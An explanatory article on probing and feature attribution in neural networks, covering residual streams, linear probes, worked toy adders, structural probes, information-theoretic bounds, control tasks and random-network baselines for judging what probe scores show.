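# Probing and feature attribution: what they can and cannot show about how a neural network works

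## What probing and feature attribution try to find out

Probing and feature attribution are two methods for studying the inside of a trained neural network. In probing, a researcher trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a property of the input from the numbers the network produces internally while processing it. The property might be a word's part of speech, or whether a statement is true. Feature attribution scores each part of the input, or each internal unit, by how much it contributed to a single output.

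Anyone who has a neural network's weights can follow every multiplication from input to output. But as the Stanford AI Lab points out in a blog post on explaining models, following the arithmetic does not answer the questions people have, such as whether a model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Answering them requires an explanation in human terms that also accurately describes the arithmetic. Probing and attribution each provide part of such an explanation, and most of the dispute about them concerns how much of it they provide.

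### Activations, tokens and directions

A neural network consists of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that stay fixed after training, and passes on a new list. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. A layer's activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each token position then carries a running activation vector from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. A layer has two parts: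 attention, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Each part takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out a normalisation step, as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

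where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has added its part but the MLP has not. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This matters for probing, because a piece of information may sit in the stream at layer 20 only because it came in with the token, or because layer 3 added it and layer 5 has already made use of it.

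The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole space, together with the weights that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect a property like "this text is in French" to line up with one coordinate. Researchers instead look for a direction, a line through the space of activation vectors along which a property may be encoded, and project the activation vector onto it to measure how strongly the property is present. The idea that models encode concepts in this way is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings, since other work has found features that spread over several interacting subspaces and fit no single line.

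A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use it because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, while many of the learned directions respond to only one.

### Testing behaviour and looking inside

Behavioural analysis studies a model only by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. This is fast and needs few resources, but very different internal procedures can produce the same answers on the inputs tested. The lecture slides *Causal abstractions of neural networks* (Potts, 2021) illustrate this with programs that label written-out numbers as even or odd. One program has stored answers for four, twenty one, thirty two, thirty six and sixty three, and returns "odd" for everything else. It gets a perfect score on those five numbers, and only a test on another even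 number, such as twenty two, reveals the problem. A better program uses only the last word. It gets twenty two and fifty six right but fails on sixteen, because its table covers only the words from one to nine. More testing would find the errors in both programs, but no finite number of tests can rule out a program with subtler errors.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use the word "structural" for methods that look inside the model, including probes, attributions and interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations during its computation, after which the researcher observes the output. The term therefore covers both observing a network and changing it. Barez and colleagues use "mechanistic" more narrowly, for work that engages with the model's internals and also intervenes to establish cause and effect. A probe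 alone does not meet this definition, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if someone changes the activations along the direction it relies on and observes the result.

### Three claims and a ladder

Suppose a probe on the middle layer of a chatbot predicts quite accurately whether the chatbot will refuse a request. Three different claims are now in the air:

1. The information is decodable. A probe of a stated kind can predict refusal from the activations at this layer.
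2. The model uses the information. Changing it inside the network changes the output in the way the information predicts.
3. The model computes its answer by particular steps. It might, say, first classify the request as harmful or harmless, then check for an exception, and settle on refusal from those two results.

The probe's accuracy is evidence only for decodability, not for the other two items on the list. People easily assume the other two as well, partly because verbs like "encodes" and "represents" can be read either way.

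Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal. At the level of association, the researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and tests whether a layer's activations h help to predict refusal y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because another concept in an earlier layer could affect both these activations and the final answer.

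To reach the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the activations with chosen values, runs the rest of the computation, and compares the refusal rate before and after. If the rate changes, then intervening on these activations affects refusal under the conditions of the test, but other mechanisms may also produce refusal, and the effect may not persist under new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. A counterfactual question is about a single run, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked. Extending the answer to other prompts requires further assumptions.

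Decodability belongs on the ladder's association rung and use on its intervention rung. The claim about steps is harder to place. Joshi and colleagues class "computes" as counterfactual language, and they argue that swapping activations does not by itself answer counterfactual questions, because the researcher must also say what stays fixed in the imagined run. Geiger and colleagues offer a fair reply, observing that a neural network is a closed system with no unobserved influences. For a single activation in a deterministic network, a researcher can run the same prompt again with that activation changed. The objection is stronger for concepts, because "had the model not recognised this request as harmful" does not specify which activations to change, or to what values. In practice, researchers test a claim about steps with many interventions, checking whether each result matches what the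 proposed steps would produce.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used wording that could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supported. The share falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted as overstatement. About one claim in eight overshot by two rungs, typically by reporting a probe result as what the model "encodes". Language models did most of the coding, and the study measured only wording, not whether the findings were wrong. A reader who sees "the model encodes X" still needs to know what the researchers did to tell what it means.

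### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the three claims come apart completely. Their network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9 and returns the sum. Between input and output it has three hidden units. For an input (i, j, k) the weights give:

- unit 1 = i + j
- unit 2 = i + j + k
- unit 3 = k
- output = 0 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2 + 0 × unit 3

On the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Only the middle unit is connected to the output, so the other two don't affect it.

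Suppose a researcher who cannot see the weights guesses that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the partial sum, and then adds the third, as a person might. Probing seems to confirm this guess even though, as Potts points out, the two units probed have no effect on the output. A probe that merely copies the value of unit 1 predicts i + j without error on all 1,000 possible inputs, and the same kind of probe on unit 3 predicts k without error.

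Unit 1 goes up and down with the output even though it contributes nothing to it, so checking for a correlation would not help the researcher. If all inputs are equally likely, the correlation between i + j and i + j + k is √(2/3), or about 0.82, because both sums depend on i and j.

An interchange intervention can test whether the network uses the partial sum in unit 1. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activation of unit 1 with its value on a source input, (4, 5, 6), which is 4 + 5 = 9. If the network used this partial sum, the output would be 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6, so the hypothesis about unit 1 is false. Under the same hypothesis, swapping unit 3 instead should give 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, but the output again stays at 6. Swapping unit 2 gives 15, the full sum for the source input, as expected if unit 2 carries the total. With (2, 1, 7) as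 the source, the partial sum would again have been 3, so the test of unit 1 could not have shown that the hypothesis was false.

Integrated gradients, a feature attribution method, adds up the output's sensitivity to a unit along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. In this network, that reduces to the change in the unit's value times its output weight. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the scores for the hidden units on (1, 2, 3) are 3 × 0 = 0, 6 × 1 = 6 and 3 × 0 = 0. The scores correctly identify the two idle units, which the probes got wrong. They don't show how the middle unit computes its value, because a unit that looked it up in a stored table of all 1,000 sums would also score 6.

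A small change to the example shows how the methods differ. If we keep the hidden units the same but set the output weights to 1, 0 and 1, the output becomes (i + j) + k. This second network does use the partial sum, and it still adds perfectly.

| On the input (1, 2, 3) | Output uses unit 2 | Output uses units 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values | 3, 6, 3 | 3, 6, 3 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Probe for i + j on unit 1 | perfect | perfect |
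| Attribution to the three inputs | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Attribution to the hidden units | 0, 6, 0 | 3, 0, 3 |
| Output after swapping in unit 1 from (4, 5, 6) | 6 | 12 |

The probe cannot tell the networks apart, because their activations are identical on every input. Attribution to the inputs cannot either, because integrated gradients gives the same attributions to any two models with the same input-output behaviour, a property Potts lists as implementation invariance. Attribution to the hidden units does separate them, and so does the swap, which also tests a definite prediction about what unit 1 contributes. The Stanford AI Lab post works through an adder of the second kind, where swapping the partial sum from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 3, 5) should change the output from 9 to 14. The post uses probes and attribution to decide where to try a swap, since a large model has too many places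 to test them all. This approach would have worked on the first adder, where the probe suggests unit 1 and the attribution score of 0 rules it out.

The table also bears on a disagreement about whether attribution is causal. Joshi and colleagues place it on the rung of association, alongside probing. Geiger and colleagues argue that integrated gradients has a clear causal meaning, because a gradient is the limiting effect of a small increase in one unit while the others stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues seem to be right about the adders. The two networks agree in every activation and every output, so no statistic of those observations could distinguish them, yet their hidden-unit scores differ. Joshi and colleagues' stronger argument is that a score describes sensitivity at one input, relative to a baseline the analyst chose, but people often report it as a fact about how the model works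 in general.

The example shows that information can be perfectly decodable from a network that makes no use of it. It doesn't show that this happens often, because its designers built in the two idle units, and nobody would train a network that way. Geiger and colleagues later applied swaps to trained models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and more recent work on language models has found milder gaps between what can be decoded and what the model uses.

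*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final layer of the residual stream to predict the right answer, using only trials on which the model had picked a wrong candidate. In one condition the probe's accuracy was 0.739, 37 times chance. The paper interprets this as information that is "present but not used". The result is good evidence that the information is present, but it is less certain that the model didn't use it, since the information may have made the right answer more likely without making it the model's top choice.

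Intervention gives a firmer result. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for an equally large set that mattered only to the probe and 1% for an equally large random set. Removing the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's output.

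## Training a probe and reading its score

A probe's score depends on choices the researcher makes before fitting it, so it helps to follow one experiment from start to finish. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, B. S. et al., 2026) probes Gemma-4-12B, an open Google model that accepts sound as well as text. Most such models first run audio through a separate speech encoder. Gemma-4-12B instead cuts the sound wave into 40-millisecond frames, turns each frame into a vector with a single linear map, and passes the vectors to its 48 layers as tokens. All further processing of the speech happens in these layers, which researchers can probe.

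### The procedure

1. Define the property and label examples of it. Rahul and colleagues used 4,620 recordings from TIMIT, a corpus of read American English with marks showing where each speech sound, or phone, begins and ends. A frame can straddle two phones, so they labelled it with the phone that covered most of it.
2. Choose the layers and token positions. The speech team took all the layers and all the audio tokens. With text the choice of position is harder. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carries of column addition in the language model Olmo-3-7B. The main results cover the last token of the prompt, a point two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, and the digits of the answer. Dalton left out probes for the result digit at the answer itself, where the token already contains it.
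3. Record the activations. The researcher runs the network on each example with its weights fixed and saves the vectors. Gemma-4-12B gives 49 per frame (the initial embedding and the output of each layer), each with 3,840 numbers. Rahul and colleagues gave the model no written instruction, because attention would have mixed the words of the instruction into the activations for the sound.
4. Choose the kind of probe. Here it was a single linear map for each property and layer.
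5. Fit the probe on part of the data. The team first rescaled every coordinate to mean zero and variance one, computing the scaling from the training part only.
6. Score it on the rest. No speaker appeared in both parts, so a probe could not do well by recognising a voice it had met in training. The exception was the probe for speaker identity, which has to know the speakers already.
7. Repeat at every layer with the same examples and the same splits, so that differences between layers come from the activations.

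The scores form a curve over depth. For pitch, the team scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean. R² rose from −0.02 at the embedding to 0.93 at layer 4, then fell to 0.24 by layer 48. For the 57 kinds of phone, they used macro-F1, which combines a probe's misses and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes. Macro-F1 rose from 0.04 at the embedding to 0.65 at layer 11, then fell to 0.08 at the end. Accuracy on speaker identity peaked at 99.7% at layer 6 and fell to 0.4% by layer 48, where chance is 0.2%.

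The exact layer where a probe's score peaks deserves little weight, since the peak is the highest of 49 noisy scores. Phone probes at layers 8 to 11 all scored within 5% of the top score. The broad order, in which pitch becomes readable at earlier layers than phones, is more secure.

### Three linear probes

For a yes/no property the usual choice is logistic regression. Given an activation vector h, the probe's probability for "yes" is

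p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weight vector w is the probe's direction. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part is the cross-entropy, which is low when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The second part penalises large weights. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples could fit almost any labelling. For more than two classes, a softmax over Wh + b replaces σ. The penalty strength λ can change which features a probe relies on with little effect on its accuracy. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports this for a logistic truth probe, whose training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 at every strength tried.

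A numerical property such as pitch calls for ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

If H holds one activation vector per row, y holds the labels, and both have mean zero, the probe's weights are w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy. The penalty term λI makes the matrix invertible even when there are more coordinates than examples. Rahul and colleagues' pitch probe is of this type, though they fitted it by gradient descent with a very small penalty.

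The third method involves no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the "yes" examples and of the "no" examples, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The score of a new example is θ·h, and a natural cut-off is halfway between the scores of the two means. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studies true and false statements, calls this a mass-mean probe.

A four-point example shows how a difference-of-means probe differs from logistic regression. A true statement contributes (1, 1) to a two-number activation, a false one contributes (−1, −1), and an unrelated feature adds either (0, 3) or (0, −3). The true statements are then at (1, 4) and (1, −2), and the false ones at (−1, 2) and (−1, −4). The first coordinate separates them perfectly, and a lightly penalised logistic probe relies almost entirely on it. The difference of means is (2, 2), which gives the true statements scores of 10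 and −2 and the false ones 2 and −10, so a cut-off at zero misclassifies half of the four points. Yet (2, 2) is the change in the activation when a statement goes from false to true and the unrelated feature stays the same.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the logistic direction a filter (the easiest direction to read from) and the difference of means a pattern (the direction in which activations move). The filter is normally the better choice for a researcher who only wants to predict the label, while the pattern suits one who wants to specify a concept or change it inside the network. The pattern also has no λ to tune and works well with paired examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if each "yes" example is paired with a "no" example that differs only in the behaviour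 of interest, the subtraction cancels whatever the two share. My four points exaggerate how much accuracy the pattern loses. On real true/false data, *The Geometry of Truth* found the two methods about equally accurate.

### From word vectors to parse trees

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors. Others soon applied the idea to the hidden states of recurrent networks. Shi, Padhi and Knight examined what syntax a translation network had learned without any being built in. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema called their probes diagnostic classifiers, a name still used occasionally.

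Alain and Bengio (2016) arrived at the same idea independently while working on images. Their paper, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained a softmax probe at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the object in the picture. The error fell at nearly every step, from 0.99 at the input to 0.76 about halfway through and 0.31 at the last block. This surprised them, because training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable.

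These probes predict one label at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested for a whole structure, the parse tree that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. An accompanying blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four links apart in the tree, through "to", "ran" and "chef". The distances between all pairs of words determine the shape of the tree, because words at distance 1, such as "chef" and "was", are directly linked.

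The structural probe consists of one matrix B, which maps each word's activation vector into a new space. The predicted tree distance between words i and j is the squared distance there:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

Hewitt and Manning fitted B on sentences with hand-made parses, minimising the average absolute gap between this quantity and the true tree distance over all pairs of words. They used the squared distance because it worked better, and a simple example helps explain why. If "was" is at (0, 0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "ran" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1), each link has its own axis. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between any two words is then the number of links between them. The plain distance between "store" and "was" would be 2, although they are four links apart.

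To parse a new sentence, the researcher computes all the predicted distances and takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins every word at the least total distance. With activations from layer 15 of BERT-large, a 2018 language model, 82.5% of the links were correct. Joining each word to the next one gets 48.9%. A stronger baseline, which passed word vectors through an untrained recurrent layer, got 59.8%, so a good part of the score doesn't require trained processing of context. The remaining 23 points are hard to explain unless training arranged the activations to follow syntax. The probe needs only a small part of the activation space, because letting B map to more than 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024, brought no further gain.

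Distances leave out the direction of each link. Hewitt and Manning fitted a second matrix so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector would match the word's depth in the tree, and this identified the root word in about 90% of sentences. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that the distances also leave out the type of link, such as subject or object. Researchers still use the method, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applies it to BERT and to later models, including ModernBERT and GPT-J.

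### Why most probes are linear

The traditional argument for linear probes is that they can compute very little on their own. A more flexible probe might compute the property from other information in the activations, and its score would then reflect the probe more than the network. (Control tasks, covered in the next section, measure how much a probe can learn by itself.) A linear probe also gives a direction that can later be used in an intervention, and its fitting problem is convex, so there are no poor local solutions.

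Another argument comes from the network's design. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) points out that important parts of a transformer read the residual stream through fixed matrices. One matrix determines what attention copies from one token to another, and another, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. If such a matrix extracts a feature as w·h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector, then activations that give the same value in two contexts can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The part of the activation that affects this value therefore lies in the same subspace in every context. The paper's theorem states this for any feature that a linear part of the network decodes.

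The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the definition. The theorem covers only features that can be read linearly, and it does not establish whether truthfulness or refusal is one of them. Saurez and colleagues exclude features that act through nonlinear steps, such as the step that determines which tokens attend to which.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced its usual linear output with a small nonlinear network. That output got about 95% of answers right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%, where chance is 1%. In some training runs the network arranged its numbers in a circle, and the linear probe then succeeded too. So a network with a nonlinear output can keep its answer in a form that a linear probe mostly misses. Standard language models have linear outputs,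 which is a reason to expect linear structure near the end of the network. That reason is weaker for the middle layers, because their output still goes through nonlinear processing.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) treats the vector that stores a sentence as a sum of terms, each tying a filler (say, a particular noun) to a role (say, subject). Under this description, a linear operation can recover the filler of a given role, and the paper constructs probes from the description instead of training them on labels.

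A nonlinear probe adds the ability to combine features. The common form is a small MLP:

ŷ = softmax(W₂ max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

Suppose activations have two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, each either 1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when the two agree. If the four combinations are equally common, the best logistic probe, which is linear, gives each a 50% probability of "yes". An MLP probe with two hidden units solves the task, because max(0, h₁ + h₂) + max(0, −h₁ − h₂) equals 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. But it is unclear whether the network being probed represents agreement or just two separate facts that the probe compares. When a linear probe fails and an MLP succeeds, Barez and colleagues advise checking the result with particular care before basing a claim on it.

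### What the score estimates

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. On their view, probing estimates the mutual information between a property T and the activations R, meaning how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains once the activations are known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's cross-entropy H_q bounds it:

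H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + (average KL divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones)

The KL divergence is never negative, so H_q is at least as large as H(T | R), and therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A balanced yes/no label carries 1 bit. If a probe's cross-entropy is 0.3 bits, the activations hold at least 0.7 bits about the label. The cross-entropy must be measured on held-out examples, because a probe can drive it towards zero on its training data by memorising the labels. With a finite test set, the bound is an estimate. Most software reports cross-entropy in nats, which you divide by 0.693 to get bits.

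Accuracy does not directly give such a bound. Suppose two probes are each right on 90% of balanced examples. The first always assigns a probability of 0.9 to the answer it predicts. Its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits, which demonstrates at least 0.53 bits of information. The second always assigns a probability of 0.999. Its errors raise its cross-entropy to almost exactly 1 bit, so the bound is close to zero.

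Since a better probe gives a tighter bound, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex. This reasoning is sound if the goal is to measure how much information there is. But they also prove that processing cannot add information about the input, and that none is lost if every word in every context gets its own distinct vector. In that case, BERT's activations for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. Alain and Bengio had met the same puzzle in ResNet-50, where deeper layers cannot hold more information about the object than the image does, yet probes on them do far better. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The photograph is more useful to someone in danger, even if the bytes contain more information.

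When the input already determines a property, the interesting question is usually how easily that property can be read from a given layer. A linear probe measures this more directly than the most powerful available probe would. Its cross-entropy still gives a valid lower bound on the layer's information about the property, though the bound may be very loose.

This is also why a low score does not show that information is absent. Belinkov quotes early papers that drew that conclusion, and Barez and colleagues list it among the inappropriate uses of probing. In Gemma-4-12B, for example, the pitch probe had an R² of −0.02 at the embedding, although each vector there is just a linear transformation of the sound wave. Turning a wave upside down leaves its pitch unchanged but reverses the sign of any weighted sum of its samples, so a linear probe can recover almost nothing about pitch, however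 much the frame reveals about it. By layer 4, the network had converted pitch into a form the probe could read.

Other low scores have several possible explanations. Dalton's probes detected carries at the last token of the prompt with 71–74% accuracy, where always guessing the more common value gives 55–57%. Probes for the digits of the result reached only about 23% at the same token, below the 25% from always guessing the most common digit. Yet the same models got at least 98 of 100 two- and four-digit sums right without writing out any reasoning. The models may not have computed the later digits by that token, or they may represent them nonlinearly. Dalton also had at most 192 training problems per model, which is few for a ten-way classifier.

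Unbalanced labels cause the opposite error, a high score for a probe that has extracted little information. If 50 of 1,000 prompts lead to a refusal, a probe that always predicts "no refusal" is 95% accurate and has extracted nothing. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because the label has only 0.29 bits of entropy, and a probe must get below that figure to show that it has extracted any information. Macro-F1 also helps, since it gives the rare class the same weight as the common one. When Rahul and colleagues probed for the start of a word, always answering "no" gave a macro-F1 of 0.47, which implies that about 89% of the frames were negative and that the same answer would have been about 89% accurate. The best probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.76.

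## Checking that a probe's score reflects the network

A probe can predict a property accurately on held-out examples even if training the network did nothing to make that property readable. The probe may have learned the task itself, using little more than the identity of each word. The property may already have been readable from the raw input. Or the probe may be detecting another property that correlated with the label in the data. Researchers have checks for all three possibilities, though they disagree about what some of the checks measure.

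### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can identify each word from the network's activations could therefore do well at part-of-speech tagging by memorising each word's usual tag, and its accuracy would be weak evidence that the network represents grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, matching the frequencies of the real tags, and kept that tag for the word in every sentence. If they assigned "adverb" to "run", it counted as an adverb in both "a long run" and "they run". The network cannot have learned these random labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

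The control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe that memorises these labels perfectly will correctly label every test word that appeared in training and have to guess only the others. If each occurrence got a new random label instead, memorised labels would not carry over to new sentences, and every probe would score at chance on held-out text. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

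Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that runs two recurrent layers over a text in both directions. They trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
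| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it also learned almost the whole random dictionary. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't help; at a dropout rate of 0.4, the large MLP's selectivity was 4.1. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal, so the control is still necessary with a linear probe.

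The second task was to find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. An MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, which gives a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which compares pairs of words through a single matrix, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still want to use the MLP, since the simpler probe seems unable to extract some information about the tree.

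Hewitt and Liang also found an error that suggests why low selectivity matters. Their MLP often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. The linear probe made this mistake less often. They suspect that the MLP picked up two cues, one for names and one for plural endings, and combined them into a distinction the network did not represent. But Pimentel and colleagues argue from the same case that the more accurate probe should mislead researchers less, because it makes fewer errors overall.

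Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation at all. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, even though knowing individual words is a large part of knowing a language. This is a fair objection to using selectivity to choose probes, but a weaker one to using it as a warning. If a probe scores 92.8% on labels that no network could have learned, we need other evidence that its 97.3% on the real labels reflects the network.

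Control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe. The linear probe that scores 71.2% on the control at ELMo's first layer scores only 65.2% at the second, apparently because word identity is harder to read there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had the same difficulty with a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on the control tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. They can help, because each word always gets the same label and the activations contain word identity. Selectivity is therefore a fair way to compare probes on one layer, but differences between layers are harder to interpret.

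Researchers can build a control task around any shortcut in their data, not just one involving words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to identify which internal states from a model's written reasoning recover a correct answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by reading a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can read position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This keeps each position's success rate, so a control probe can still exploit position, and any advantage of the real probe has to come from differences between states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this shuffled control. The average advantage in AUROC,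 the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Was the answer already in the input?

The simplest comparison is with a probe of the same kind trained on the input itself, or on word vectors that ignore context. The next simplest is with a probe trained on a network that has the same design but random weights. Hewitt and Liang made this second comparison by running an untrained recurrent layer over ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on that layer's output tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer, so nearly all of that accuracy requires no trained processing of context. On the dependency task, the bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the untrained layer, 84.5% on ELMo's second layer and 89.7% on its first, so training made a real difference.

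Probes on the untrained and trained layers were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained layer and 31.4 on the trained one. Hewitt and Liang take this to mean that a probe on the trained layer relies less on word identity and reaches about the same accuracy by using information that training added. This is plausible, but they infer it from how hard it is for a probe to memorise on that layer and did not directly observe what the probe uses.

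A probe can also appear to find information about a task in an untrained network. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and reported brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They did this to show that an analysis can produce false positives when it makes many comparisons and doesn't correct for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced an equivalent result with BERT. They set its weights at random, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. A simple probe still predicted whether the sentiment was positive or negative with better than chance accuracy.

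A random network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different vectors, so the average of the vectors in a sentence retains some information about which words it contained. A probe with labelled examples can learn which of those words go with praise. Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for the probe's score, because the probe can beat it even when the network has learned nothing.

Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with many random ones. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and one on each of B randomised copies, and then computes

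p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes at the usual 5% level only if it beats all 20. On sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none passed this test. The later layers came closer. The middle layers did pass on part-of-speech tags, so the test doesn't reject every result.

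The sentiment experiment shows only that this probe, used in this way, gives no good evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment. If even one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, and the layer fails. Averaging over the sentence also favours a probe that in effect counts words. A probe on a single token, or on sentences such as "not a dreadful film", might well give a different result.

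It also matters which weights the researcher randomises. Méloux and colleagues probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the location of places named in a text. For comparison, they kept the model's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone predicted location better than chance. Probes on the last layers did better in the trained model than in the randomised one, so the trained layers had added information about location. Randomising the embeddings too would have mixed the effect of training the layers with the effect of training the embeddings.

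### Information and ease of reading

The success of such baselines fits the proof by Pimentel and colleagues that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself. The proof requires only that different sentences produce different activations, so that one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. It therefore also applies to a random network that keeps all sentences distinct, and measuring the mutual information between activations and syntax cannot distinguish that network from a trained one.

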